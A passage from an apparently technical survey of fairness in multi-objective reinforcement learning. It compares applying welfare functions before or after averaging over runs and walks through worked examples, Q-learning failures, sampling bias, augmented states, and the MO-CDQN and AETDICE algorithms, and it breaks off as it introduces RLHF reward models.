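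The choice of unit matters even when nothing is left to chance. If the system favours Ada one day and Ben the next, each has 10 after two days, compared with 8 from sharing. Alternating scores higher than sharing when the two days are judged together (ln 100 against ln 64), but lower when each day is judged separately (ln 9 against ln 16).

### Three places to apply the function

ESR applies W to the total from each run, or episode, and SER applies it to the long-run average. Mertens and colleagues also consider a third option, *per step*, which applies W to the rewards from each step, sums the results over the run, and then averages over runs.

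The per-step version suits harms that depend on a single moment. In one of their examples, a car hits an obstacle, and the risk of injury rises faster than the force of the impact. Many light bumps do not add up to one serious crash, so it makes sense to score each impact separately.

Scoring each step separately works badly when the value of one step depends on another. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return* (Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2018) describes a cook who has limited time to gather fish and firewood and needs two pieces of wood to grill each fish. Neither is worth anything without the other, so every step scores zero even if the cook ends up with enough of both for a good dinner. The product of Ada's and Ben's utilities fails in the same way if the system can help only one of them at a time and the other gets 0.

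### Three employees and three toxic tasks

Mertens and colleagues argue that one problem can involve several timescales. In their example, three employees share three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. Each employee does one task a day for 30 days. Apart from random variation, an employee's daily dose is (1 − skill) × the toxicity of the task.

| Daily dose | Task 1 (toxicity 70) | Task 2 (toxicity 25) | Task 3 (toxicity 10) |
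|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 (skill 0.75) | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Employee 2 (skill 0.60) | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Employee 3 (skill 0.20) | 56 | 20 | 8 |

An S-shaped curve turns each dose into a utility, which is close to 1 well below a limit, ½ at the limit and close to 0 well above it. The limit is 25 for a day and 400 for a month. The score is the sum of the three employees' utilities. The researchers trained one policy for each of the three placements of the curve, and a fourth to maximise the product of all three scores.

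| Curve applied to | Policy learned | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Each day's dose | Employees mostly keep the tasks that match their skill | No control over monthly totals |
| Each month's total (ESR) | Employees switch tasks | Around 400 a month for everyone, sometimes above the daily limit |
| Average monthly total (SER) | Employees 1 and 2 rotate, at employee 3's expense | Employees 1 and 2 stay under 400, employee 3 does not |
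| All three | Employee 3 mostly does task 1 | Employee 3 is even worse off than under SER |

The daily and monthly limits conflict. If employees 1, 2 and 3 keep tasks 1, 2 and 3 respectively, each has an average daily dose below 25, but employee 1 accumulates 525 in a month. To reduce that total, someone else has to do task 1 on some days, which puts them over the daily limit.

No schedule can bring all three averages down to 400. Dividing each dose by (1 − skill) gives the toxicity of the task, and the toxicities of the three tasks always total 105 a day, or 3,150 a month. If everyone had the same monthly dose D, then 4D + 2.5D + 1.25D = 3,150, so D would be about 406.

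The learned policies are weaker evidence of what each placement recommends. The next table shows scores for three fixed schedules, calculated with the researchers' formulas but without the random variation. Every month is then the same, so ESR and SER give the same monthly score.

| Schedule | Monthly doses (employees 1, 2, 3) | Monthly score | Product of all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps their starting task | 525, 300, 240 | 1.92 | **10.9** |
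| Equal exposure | 406, 406, 406 | 1.40 | Below 6 |
| Employee 3 always does task 1, employee 1 task 2, employee 2 task 3 | 188, 120, 1,680 | **1.98** | 7.9 |

Sacrificing employee 3 scores higher than equal exposure under both ESR and SER, so the policy that kept everyone near 400 was probably not the best one for ESR. The combined policy also seems to have been worse than leaving everyone where they started. Some of the differences between the policies may come from the learning algorithms, since Mertens and colleagues used a different one for each objective. They call the experiments an illustrative proof of concept.

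The sacrifice comes from the shape of the curve. Once someone is far above the limit, further exposure barely lowers the score, so concentrating the harm on one person gives a better overall score. The curve is not concave in that range, and applying it over a different timescale doesn't change that. A designer who wants to protect employee 3 needs a function that is concave throughout, or a separate limit on each person's dose.

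### One-off and repeated decisions

In their survey of reinforcement learning, Roijers and colleagues recommended SER when a policy runs many times and its returns accumulate, for example because the same user comes back. They recommended ESR when each run serves a different user. The usual advice in the field, to use SER for repeated decisions and ESR for one-off ones, is less careful because it leaves out whether returns accumulate.

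Even for a single user, repeating a decision is not enough to justify SER. Hayes and colleagues use SER for a daily commute, reasoning that early days make up for late ones. Roijers and colleagues (2018) use commuting to make the opposite point, that a mix of very good and very bad journeys probably isn't worth the same as a steady average one. Whether early days make up for late ones depends on what the commuter cares about. Arriving 20 minutes early on Tuesday makes up for being 20 minutes late on Monday if only total travel time matters, but not if being late on Monday means missing an exam.

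When the numbers stand for different people, the designer also has to ask whether the same people return each time. Suppose a clinic sees two new patients every day and flips a coin to decide which of them gets 9 and which gets 1. After 1,000 days, the average is about 5 for both the first and the second patient of the day, but 1,000 patients got 9 and the other 1,000 got 1. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) makes the general point that a patient cares about their own outcome, not the overall average.

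One remedy is to give each of the 2,000 patients a separate entry in the list of utilities. The coin then scores 1,000 × ln 9 ≈ 2,197, and sharing scores 1,000 × ln 16 ≈ 2,773. Because the rule sums logarithms, combining the two patients' utilities each day and then adding up the days gives the same totals.

The coin gives each patient a fair chance, which a defender of averaging first can cite in reply. But an average over runs doesn't show that anyone had a chance. If the clinic favours the first patient on odd dates and the second on even dates, the averages are still 5 and 5, and SER gives this policy the same score as the coin. Yet for patients whose appointments are already fixed, the date settles the result in advance. The same problem can arise when developers of a language model average over prompts from different users.

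The advice about one-off decisions is also unreliable. The argument for fair chances is strongest in Diamond's example, where a single coin toss decides who gets a single good. Knowing whether a decision will be repeated lets a designer judge whether luck will even out for the people affected, but not whether a fair chance has value when luck doesn't even out.

Some systems need two units. Mertens and colleagues mention a company that cares about both the average time an order takes, which determines its costs, and the few customers who wait very long. The company can average over orders for its costs, but has to score each customer's wait separately.

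### How much the past should count

If the same people do come back, the system needs a rule for how earlier results affect the current decision. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, compare three. *Instantaneous fairness* looks only at the current round. *Perfect recall* adds up everything each person has ever received. *Past-discounted fairness* also keeps a running total, but shrinks it every round:

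new total = γ × old total + utility from this round

The factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the rule is instantaneous, and at 1 it has perfect recall.

In their first example, Alice and Bob repeatedly divide a cake and a donut. Alice values the cake at 0.2 and the donut at 0.5, while Bob values them at 0.3 and 0.5. A system that maximises the lower of their two values in each round always gives Alice the donut, because the worse-off person then gets 0.3 instead of 0.2. After ten rounds, Alice has 5 and Bob has 3. If the system maximised the lower ten-round total instead, it could give Alice the donut six times and Bob four times, and both would have 3.8.

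Perfect recall can overcompensate someone who joins late. Suppose Alice is alone for ten rounds and receives 1 unit in each. Bob then joins, and from now on only one of them can receive the unit each round. A system with perfect recall that favours whoever has less gives Bob the next ten units, although Alice took nothing from him. If the system instead discounts past units by a factor of γ each round, Bob gets five units before Alice gets another when γ = 0.9, and one when γ = 0.5.

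Kumar and Yeoh argue for discounting mainly on computational grounds. A system that learns to be fair over time has to include the running totals in its description of the situation. If nobody can receive more than 1 unit per round, a total with perfect recall can reach 1,000 after 1,000 rounds, while a discounted total never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Rounded to whole units, two people's totals can form about a million combinations with perfect recall, but only about a hundred with discounting. In Kumar and Yeoh's experiments, a learning system found fair policies with discounting but failed with perfect recall as the number of rounds grew.

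This is a good reason to discount if the system can't learn otherwise, but it doesn't show that old disadvantages matter less. Kumar and Yeoh also cite evidence that people forgive older wrongs more readily, but this doesn't show that people are right to do so. Kumar and Yeoh accept that a full record is especially relevant to long-term funding for health care or education, where an early disadvantage can last. A simpler solution to the late-joiner problem is to count only the rounds in which both people took part.

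The designer also has to decide whether to record past results or past chances. If Ben lost a fair draw last month, he has a stronger claim this month only if results are recorded, because he and Ada had the same chance.

### Every outcome is a gamble in finer detail

In *Preference Aggregation after Harsanyi*, Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2008) argue that what looks like an outcome in one description is a gamble in a more detailed one, and that a group that combines stakeholders' values before averaging over uncertain outcomes can keep changing its mind as it adds detail.

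In their example, Alice and Bob must decide together whether to order dessert, without knowing what it will be. Going without dessert has a utility of 0 for each of them. Ordering it has an expected utility of 8 for Alice and 4 for Bob, so both want it. The group adds up their utilities and averages their probabilities. The table shows what happens as they describe the dessert more precisely.

| Possible dessert | Probability (Alice, Bob) | Utility (Alice, Bob) | Group probability | Group utility |
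|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two possibilities** | | | | |
| Ice cream | 1/4, 3/4 | −16, 16 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Pie | 3/4, 1/4 | 16, −32 | 1/2 | −16 |
| **Three possibilities** | | | | |
| Chocolate ice cream | 1/8, 1/2 | 68, −136 | 5/16 | −68 |
| Vanilla ice cream | 1/8, 1/4 | −100, 320 | 3/16 | 220 |
| Pie | 3/4, 1/4 | 16, −32 | 1/2 | −16 |

If "dessert" counts as a single outcome, it is worth 8 + 4 = 12 to the group, which orders it. If dessert is divided into two possible outcomes, it is worth −8, and the group declines. With three, it is worth 12 again. Alice expects 8 and Bob expects 4 in every case. Hild and colleagues show that adding suitable details can reverse the group's decision any number of times, even endlessly.

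The reversals occur because a utility for "ice cream" already depends partly on a guess about the flavour, and Alice and Bob guess differently. *The Instability of Robust Aggregation* (Hild, 2001) gives the example of directors who are considering building a factory in Europe. They can treat "owning the factory" as one outcome, or divide it according to whether the euro rises, and then by how much. Each division reveals that what they had treated as a utility was a mixture of beliefs and utilities.

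The problem extends beyond sums. *Stable Aggregation of Preferences* finds that all but some exceptional rules of this kind are unstable, and that every rule satisfying a Pareto condition is unstable. Averaging first avoids the problem because a consistent refinement leaves each person's expected utility unchanged, so W is always applied to the same list. Mongin and Pivato suggest that this will be the real reason if averaging first eventually prevails.

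### Where to stop

If everyone agrees on one set of probabilities, the reversals disappear for a plain sum. When Alice, Bob and the group all use the same forecast, the value of "ice cream" is the average value of the flavours, so describing the outcome in more detail doesn't change the result. This is another reason for a public service to use a single forecast.

With a concave W, a single forecast isn't enough to determine an option's score when combining first, because the score also depends on what counts as one outcome. If "the system flips a coin" counts as one outcome in which Ada and Ben have 5 each, combining first gives the coin flip a score of ln 25. If heads and tails count as separate outcomes, the score is ln 9. Averaging first is the same as combining first with the whole lottery treated as one outcome. By Jensen's inequality, dividing outcomes more finely can lower an option's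 score but never raise it. The ranking can nevertheless reverse repeatedly if the analyst divides one option's outcomes and then another's.

In principle, the regress ends when the description includes everything that anyone cares about. Broome (2008), in *Can There Be a Preference-Based Utilitarianism?*, defines outcomes this way, as complete histories of the world with no uncertainty left. Hild and colleagues reply that no human could apply a rule to such descriptions, and conclude that combining values first "looks like a pipe dream".

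An analyst can stop refining outcomes when the remaining uncertainty is too small to change the ranking, so that conclusion is too strong. Combining first puts *share* ahead of the coin by ln 16 − ln 9 ≈ 0.58. Suppose each person's 4 from sharing is really an even chance of 3 or 5. The score for *share* falls by about 0.06, so *share* stays ahead, and refining the coin's results could only widen that lead. If the 4 is really an even chance of 7.5 or 0.5, the score falls by 1.45, and *share* drops behind unless the coin's results contain similar risks.

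The analyst therefore has to look for large hidden risks in every option, especially the leading one, and describe all the options in the same detail. A simulator can hide such risks. For example, if it records only whether a clinic treated a patient, and gives every treated patient the same utility, it has already averaged over the chance that the treatment fails before the analyst applies W.

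## Training a policy for each order

After choosing an order, a welfare function and the span of one outcome, the designer has to write them as an objective that a learning algorithm can maximise. The names SER and ESR can mislead here because they describe whether a function is applied to returns before or after averaging, while the arguments for each order concern people's utilities.

Suppose again that the returns are hours of care, and that Ada's and Ben's utilities are the square roots of their hours. Ada and Ben are then both indifferent between the coin and *share*, so an evaluator who averages first should be indifferent too. But SER with the sum of logarithms selects the coin when applied to the hours. SER on raw returns amounts to averaging first only if each person's utility is linear in their return.

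### Writing the objective

In *AETDICE*, Kim and colleagues use a form that keeps the two kinds of function apart:

G(E[F(R)])

R is the list of returns from one run. F turns it into a list of scores for that run, E averages each score over runs, and G combines the averages into one number. The objectives discussed so far all fit this form.

| Objective | F, within each run | G, after averaging |
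|---|---|---|
| SER on raw returns | Leaves the returns unchanged | W |
| Averaging first | Each person's own utility | W |
| Combining first | W of everyone's utilities | Leaves the average unchanged |
| Mixture with weight a on chances | Each person's utility, plus W of those utilities as an extra entry | a × W of the average utilities + (1 − a) × the extra entry's average |

The formula alone does not always show the order, because a curved F can represent either people's own attitudes to risk or a concern for equality. The designer should record which one each function represents.

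### Optimising the whole policy

When averaging comes first, the value of an action depends on what the policy does elsewhere, so the algorithm has to optimise the policy as a whole. It can do this by choosing *visit frequencies*. The visit frequency dₜ(s, a) is the probability that, at step t of a run, the system is in *state* s (a description of the current situation) and takes action a.

Let rᵢ(s, a) be the reward that stakeholder i gets from action a in state s. If utility is linear in return, the problem is to maximise W(m₁, …, mₙ), where

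mᵢ = Σₜ Σₛ,ₐ dₜ(s, a) rᵢ(s, a)

is stakeholder i's expected return. The frequencies can't be negative, and some policy must be able to produce them, which adds two *flow constraints*:

- At the start, Σₐ d₀(s, a) = p₀(s), where p₀(s) is the probability that a run begins in state s.
- After that, Σₐ dₜ₊₁(s′, a) = Σₛ,ₐ dₜ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a), where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The system is in each state exactly as often as its earlier actions lead there.

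Expected returns are linear in the frequencies, so if W is concave, the score is a concave function of the frequencies and any local maximum is also a global maximum. In state s at step t, the resulting policy takes action a with probability dₜ(s, a) divided by the total frequency of s at that step.

The example of Ada and Ben has only one state and one step. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the frequencies of *favour Ada*, *share* and *favour Ben*, the algorithm maximises

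ln(9p₁ + 4p₂ + p₃) + ln(p₁ + 4p₂ + 9p₃)

The solution is the fair coin, with p₁ = p₃ = ½ and p₂ = 0. A deterministic policy must set one frequency to 1 and the others to 0, and the best such policy scores only ln 16. When combining comes first, randomising never improves on the best deterministic policy. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, note that ESR therefore always has a deterministic optimal policy.

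### Why ordinary Q-learning fails

*Q-learning*, a standard reinforcement learning method, estimates the return the system can expect from then on for each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest estimate. A common multi-objective version estimates a list of returns for each action and applies W to each list before comparing actions. In the example, the lists are (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9), so the system chooses *share*. The designer wanted to average first, but the system gives the answer for combining first because it compares only single actions, not mixtures of them.

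Q-learning can also miss the best deterministic policy. In *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, Ding and colleagues tested Q-learning on a small problem called Space Traders. A ship flies from planet A to planet B and back, choosing one of three routes each way. The two objectives to combine, success and time, belong to one user, but the difficulty is the same with two people.

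| Route | Chance of success, outward | Time, outward | Chance of success, return | Time, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 100% | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 6 (1 if it fails) | 90% | 8 (7 if it fails) |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 85% | 0 |

The system should minimise average time, provided that at least 88% of missions succeed. This is an averaging-first objective, since a single mission either succeeds or fails and a success rate only exists across missions. The best deterministic policy flies direct on the way out and indirect on the way back. The table shows which policy each of 20 training runs ended with, first with a constant learning rate (how far each new experience shifts an estimate) and then with one that fell gradually to zero.

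| Policy (outward, return) | Missions that succeed | Average time | Runs, constant rate | Runs, falling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, indirect | 90% | **14.5** | 1 | 0 |
| Indirect, direct | 90% | 19.9 | 13 | 20 |
| Indirect, indirect | 100% | 22 | 4 | 0 |
| Indirect, teleport | 85% | 12 | 2 | 0 |

Ding and colleagues explain that the failure comes from choosing each action locally. At planet B, the direct route succeeds 90% of the time, which meets the target, and it is faster than the indirect one, so the system always flies direct from B. But if it also flies direct on the way out, a tenth of its missions fail before reaching B, and the overall success rate is only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The system cannot detect those lost missions from what it observes at B. Because it always returns by the direct route, it can meet the target only by taking the slow route out.

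Ding and colleagues considered only deterministic policies, because some applications require them. The flow constraints show how this restriction increases the average time. Suppose the ship takes the indirect route out on 20% of missions, teleports on the other 80%, and always returns by the indirect route. It reaches B on 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 88% of missions and succeeds on all of those. The average time is 0.2 × 22 + 0.8 × 0.85 × 10 = 11.2, compared with 14.5 for the best deterministic policy.

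Noisy estimates are a second problem. With a constant learning rate, two of the 20 runs ended with a policy that misses the target. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a small error in an estimate can only lead the system to choose a slightly worse action, but with a threshold it can make an unacceptable policy look like the best one. In another experiment, the policy of flying direct both ways briefly ranked first after a few lucky successes in a row, although its true success rate is 81%.

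Ding and colleagues tried three remedies, each with a falling learning rate:

- *Changing the reward.* The researchers subtracted a point as soon as a mission failed, so that the system's record at B would reflect the risk taken on the way out. All 20 runs then found the best policy. But when the researchers added an intermediate stop, which delayed the penalty, the system went back to the slower policy.
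- *Tracking other runs.* The system also estimated how often it reached each state and what happened in runs that did not reach it. Again, all 20 runs succeeded. But when the researchers swapped the time costs of the two legs so that a different policy was best, every run still chose the old one. The system had counted its own exploratory moves as if they belonged to its final policy.
- *Choosing a whole policy at the start.* The system picked one of the nine deterministic policies before each mission and learned how well each performed. It found the best one in all but one run across all versions of the problem.

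The last remedy works because it avoids choosing actions separately in each state, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With three actions per state, two states give nine policies and ten states give 59,049. Ding and colleagues instead suggest *policy gradient* methods, which adjust action probabilities throughout the policy in the direction that raises the overall score.

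### The bias in small samples

Policy gradient methods estimate the score from sampled runs. When averaging comes first, the obvious estimate averages each person's utility over a few runs and applies W to the averages. This estimate is biased, and if W is concave, it is too low on average by Jensen's inequality.

For the fair coin, the true score is ln 25 ≈ 3.22. A single run gives either (9, 1) or (1, 9), so the estimate is always ln 9 ≈ 2.20, which is the score for combining first. With two runs, the coin is equally likely to land the same way twice, which gives ln 9, or once each way, which gives ln 25. The average estimate is 0.5 × 2.20 + 0.5 × 3.22 ≈ 2.71.

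| Runs in each estimate | Average estimate for the coin | *Share* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | **2.77** |
| 2 | 2.71 | **2.77** |
| 3 | **2.91** | 2.77 |
| 10 | **3.15** | 2.77 |
| True value | **3.22** | 2.77 |

A designer who uses one or two runs per estimate will train the system to share, even though the formula in the code appears to average first. In effect, an estimate from n runs treats those runs as a single outcome and combines people's interests before averaging over such outcomes. The designer has to use more runs in each estimate, because the estimates are too low on average and averaging thousands of them does not correct this.

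Another solution is to keep a running estimate of each person's expected utility and use it to set weights. With the sum of logarithms, a small gain for someone who expects m raises the score by 1/m per unit. If Ada currently expects 6 and Ben 4, their weights are 1/6 and 1/4. *Favour Ben* is then worth 1/6 + 9/4 ≈ 2.42, *favour Ada* 9/6 + 1/4 = 1.75, and *share* 4/6 + 4/4 ≈ 1.67, so the algorithm makes *favour Ben* more likely. When both expect 5, the two unequal actions are worth 2 each and *share* is worth 1.6, so the policy keeps choosing between those two with a fair coin. The weights have to keep changing during training. If the designer froze them at 1/5 each, ordinary reinforcement learning could settle on *favour Ada* every time, since it would score the same as the coin. GX-Chen and colleagues mention methods of this general kind, which update two sets of estimates at different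 speeds, as an example of the extra complexity SER requires.

For some welfare functions, using separate runs can remove the bias completely. To estimate the product of Ada's and Ben's expected utilities, the algorithm can multiply Ada's utility in one run by Ben's in another. For the coin, the four equally likely pairs of runs give 9, 81, 1 and 9. Their average is 25, which equals the product of the expected utilities, 5 × 5. The estimates vary widely, so the algorithm still needs to average many of them.

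GX-Chen and colleagues use a related idea to train systems that give varied answers. They draw several answers from the policy, take the highest score under each of several reward functions, and average those scores. In Diamond's example, with two draws and one reward function per person, someone whose chance of getting the good is p gets it in at least one draw with probability 1 − (1 − p)². Giving the good to Ada therefore scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and flipping a coin scores (0.75 + 0.75)/2 = 0.75. Since 1 − (1 − p)² is a concave function of p, which is each person's expected utility, this objective averages over outcomes first, yet the algorithm can estimate it without bias.

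### Combining first requires a memory

When combining comes first, the algorithm applies W to each run's results and then averages, so each run gives an unbiased sample of the score. But the best action depends on what people have already received. Suppose one decision remains in a run, with the usual three actions. The table shows the product of Ada's and Ben's final totals, which ranks the actions the same way as the sum of their logarithms.

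| Received so far (Ada, Ben) | *Favour Ada* | *Share* | *Favour Ben* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) | 19 × 3 = 57 | 14 × 6 = 84 | 11 × 11 = **121** |
| (2, 10) | 11 × 11 = **121** | 14 × 6 = 84 | 3 × 19 = 57 |

A policy that takes the earlier returns into account always helps whoever is behind and scores ln 121 ≈ 4.80. If the two histories are equally likely and the policy can't tell them apart, its best action is to share, which scores ln 84 ≈ 4.43. Kim and colleagues calculate that even if Ada has received only 2 and Ben nothing, the best action changes from *share* to *favour Ben*, because 3 × 9 = 27 is greater than 6 × 4 = 24.

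The solution is to add everyone's accrued returns to the state, which gives an *augmented state*. The algorithm also needs a single reward for each step. Kim and colleagues use the change in welfare that the step causes:

reward = W(accrued returns + this step's returns) − W(accrued returns)

When the algorithm adds up these rewards, each intermediate value of W is added once and subtracted once, so only the welfare of the final totals remains. Suppose a run lasts two days and the system favours Ada on the first and Ben on the second. The first reward is the welfare of the first day's returns, ln 9 ≈ 2.20, with nothing subtracted because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The second reward is ln 100 − ln 9 ≈ 2.41. The total is ln 100 ≈ 4.61, the welfare of (10, 10).

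The problem is now ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward, so standard algorithms such as Q-learning can solve it. An earlier method gave the system the whole score as one reward at the end of the run. That is equally correct, but rewarding every step gives the algorithm more frequent feedback. The cancellation is exact only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, so the designer should turn off the discounting that many algorithms apply to future rewards.

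The augmented state space can be very large. With ten stakeholders and accrued returns rounded to 11 levels, each original state becomes 11¹⁰ (about 26 billion) augmented states. The augmented state can omit a stakeholder's accrued return if it enters the objective only linearly, because past returns then don't affect the value of further ones. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, add that the policy may not need accrued returns at all if they are always the same whenever the system reaches a given state. This happens when nothing is random, or when all rewards arrive at the end of a run.

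### Learning the distribution of returns

In 2018, Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé introduced the first algorithm designed for ESR with nonlinear functions. Their *Expected Utility Policy Gradient* gives the policy the current state and the returns accrued so far, and makes actions more likely when the whole run scores well under W. It learns from complete runs, which can make it slow.

Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, adapted Q-learning to the same purpose. Ordinary Q-learning stores only expected returns, and these are not enough when combining comes first. The expected returns of the coin are (5, 5), which look better than (4, 4) even though the coin's results are worse under W. Their algorithm, MO-CDQN, therefore learns a probability for every combination of future returns on a grid. To choose an action, it takes these steps:

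1. A neural network predicts the probability of each combination of future returns after each action.
2. The algorithm adds the accrued returns to every combination.
3. It applies W to each resulting list of totals and averages the results, weighted by probability.
4. It selects an action at random, with higher probabilities for actions that score better.

After each step, the algorithm compares its prediction with the observed reward plus its prediction for the next state, and adjusts the network to bring the two closer.

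Chouaki and colleagues prove that the method finds an optimal policy if γK is less than 1, where γ is the discount factor and K is the most that W can change when one person's return changes by one unit. This condition is puzzling, because dividing every value of W by ten also divides K by ten but doesn't change which policy is best. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for the method than the proof is.

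They compared MO-CDQN with the 2018 algorithm and a later policy gradient method on six standard test problems, giving the older methods twice as many training steps. MO-CDQN learned better policies in fewer steps. On a task that involved collecting two kinds of ore, it reached the optimal policy, which neither older method had done after five million steps.

A second version trains several policies at once, each for a different welfare function, and lets them all learn from the same runs. This suits a designer who is unsure how strongly W should penalise inequality. It outperformed the other methods on nine of the ten functions in the main comparison. But each of its five policies could learn from 500,000 shared steps, while each separately trained policy had 100,000, so the comparison measures how efficiently the methods use the same total number of steps.

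The grid limits how many stakeholders MO-CDQN can handle. With 21 levels each, two stakeholders require 441 combinations, three require 9,261 and five require about four million. The method also needs a fixed list of actions, so it can't directly control something continuous, such as a dose or a speed.

Full distributions also matter when the designer doesn't yet know W and wants to discard policies that no reasonable W would select. The designer can discard *share* if W will apply to expected returns, because the coin gives both people higher expectations, but must keep it if W will apply within each run. In the second case, the designer can test for *ESR dominance* by comparing whole distributions of returns. For example, a coin between (9, 1) and (1, 9) dominates a coin between (8.9, 0.9) and (0.9, 8.9), because it gives both people more whichever way it lands. The first coin does not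 dominate *share*, since one person always ends up with less than 4.

### Rewards after deployment

A conventional policy no longer needs rewards after training, because it acts on the state alone. Vamplew and Foale point out that a policy with an augmented state still needs them to update its record of accrued returns.

In a video game or simulation, the rewards used in training are usually still available afterwards, but elsewhere they may be expensive or impossible to measure. Robot developers sometimes calculate rewards using thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors or accelerometers that they would like to remove after training. A public service might have a similar problem if it measured people's utilities through interviews during a pilot but could not interview everyone later.

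One substitute is a model that predicts the rewards, but Vamplew and Foale show that swapping it in after training can fail. In their example, W is the minimum, and the system first chooses between two paths:

- On the risky path, one objective receives 4 and the other 0, at even odds. The system can then give 4 to either of them. If it knows which one is behind, both always end up with 4.
- On the safe path, both always end up with 3.

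A system trained with true rewards takes the risky path. If the true rewards are then replaced by a reward model, the model outputs the average, (2, 2), whichever objective received the 4. The system never encountered that record in training and can't determine from it which objective is behind, so it chooses wrongly half the time and the average minimum falls to 2. A system trained with the reward model from the start would have taken the safe path and achieved 3. The designer should therefore find out which signals will be available once the system is in use and train the policy on those.

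### Handling both layers with AETDICE

Some objectives need a nonlinear function both within each run and after averaging. One such objective averages each person's utility over outcomes before aggregating, when utilities are curved functions of total return, like the square roots of hours in the first example. Another is a mixture that counts both chances and outcomes. AETDICE, an algorithm by Kim and colleagues, combines the two techniques above. It adds accrued returns to the state, uses the change in each entry of F as a reward, and then optimises visit frequencies in this larger problem. The optimisation is concave whenever G is concave, whatever the shape of F.

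AETDICE learns *offline*, from a fixed set of recorded runs, so the system doesn't have to experiment on people during training. It works as follows:

1. For every recorded step, calculate the accrued returns and the change in each entry of F.
2. Look for visit frequencies that maximise G, minus a penalty for departing from the frequencies in the data. A number β sets the size of the penalty.
3. While doing so, learn a weight μᵢ for each entry of F. At the solution, μᵢ is the amount by which G would rise if that entry's average rose by one unit. With the sum of logarithms this is 1/mᵢ, the same weight as in the policy gradient method above.
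4. Also learn a value ν for each augmented state. An action's advantage e is its weighted reward, plus the value of the state it leads to, minus the value of the current state.
5. Give each recorded action an importance of 1 + e/β, or zero if that is negative, and train a policy to imitate the recorded actions in proportion to their importance.

The separate weights also avoid the sampling bias, because the algorithm never has to apply G to an average from a small sample.

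In one experiment, a simulated taxi served two groups of passengers who lived far apart, and each run lasted 50 steps. The combining-first policy served both groups in every run. The averaging-first policy served only one group in each run, chosen at random, like the coin between Ada and Ben. At a point where the taxi had already served one group three times, the combining-first policy switched to the other group, while the averaging-first policy kept serving the same one.

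Kim and colleagues also trained policies for a compromise between the two orders. The compromise raises each return in a run to the power α, averages the results across runs, and then applies a concave function to the averages. At α = 1 it is the same as averaging first, and as α falls to 0 it approaches combining first by summing the logarithms of the returns. For Ada and Ben, the coin scores higher than *share* when α is above ½. In the taxi experiment, the compromise policy sometimes served both groups in a run and sometimes only one.

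The next table shows results from a simulated maze with three goals, where the system earned rewards for staying close to each goal. The first two scores use different scales, so they are comparable only within a column.

| Policy trained for | Combining-first score | Averaging-first score | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining first | **6.79** | 10.15 | 86 |
| Compromise, α = ½ | 4.72 | 11.14 | 120 |
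| Averaging first | −0.19 | **12.81** | **214** |

Each policy did best on its own objective. The averaging-first policy earned about two and a half times as much in total as the combining-first policy, because it could stay near one goal instead of travelling between all three. The reduction in total from balancing every run will differ in other settings, but a designer can measure it the same way before choosing an order.

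AETDICE was not always the best method for a single order. In this maze, a standard offline algorithm with an augmented state reached a combining-first score of 7.20, so a designer who only wants to combine first may do better with that simpler approach. AETDICE is more useful when both layers are nonlinear. Kim and colleagues tested this case on a simulated four-legged robot that could move in two directions, using an F that rewarded specialising within a run and a G that rewarded balance across runs. AETDICE scored 13.69, and the best method designed for another objective scored 13.05. These scores are sums of logarithms, so the product of the two averages was about 1.9 times as high with AETDICE.

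The main limitation is that the recorded runs have to cover the accrued returns that a good policy would encounter, as well as the right states and actions. Kim and colleagues measured this in a small grid world with three objectives, on a scale where 0 is the performance of the policy that collected the data and 1 is the best possible.

| Recorded runs | Augmented states covered | Score | Covered after relabelling | Score after relabelling |
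|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 32% | 0.68 | 74% | 0.80 |
| 100 | 61% | 0.81 | 95% | 0.92 |

*Relabelling* copies a recorded step and gives the copy different accrued returns. This is valid as long as what people have already received doesn't affect how the environment responds to an action. If it does, for instance because patients who have had little care respond differently to treatment, the designer has to include the patients' condition in the original state. Relabelling can't fill in situations that never appear in the data.

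Kim and colleagues also ran AETDICE with 100 objectives, and it outperformed simple imitation of the recorded runs. But they derived all 100 from the same two rewards, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work for 100 people whose interests are largely independent.

### What each order requires

The first column below assumes that each person's utility is linear in their return. If it isn't, averaging first has the requirements in the last column.

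| | Averaging first | Combining first | Nonlinear in both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | May have to randomise | Can be deterministic | May have to randomise |
| Memory | Current state and step, if the policy can randomise | Also each stakeholder's accrued return | Also the accrued returns that enter F nonlinearly |
| Training data | Many runs per estimate, or separately learned weights | Unbiased scores from single runs, but data must cover accrued returns | Separately learned weights, and data that cover accrued returns |
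| Rewards after deployment | Not needed for a fixed policy | Usually needed, or a reward model also used in training | Usually needed, or a reward model also used in training |
| Computation | Concave optimisation over the whole policy | Ordinary reinforcement learning on a much larger set of states | Concave optimisation on the larger set of states |

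## Reward models and language models

Nobody can write down the utility that Ada and Ben get from every answer a language model might give, so developers estimate it from human judgements. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A *reward model* then learns to give each response a score, r, that predicts these choices. For responses y and z to prompt x, the predicted probability that a rater prefers y is

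1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, z)]))

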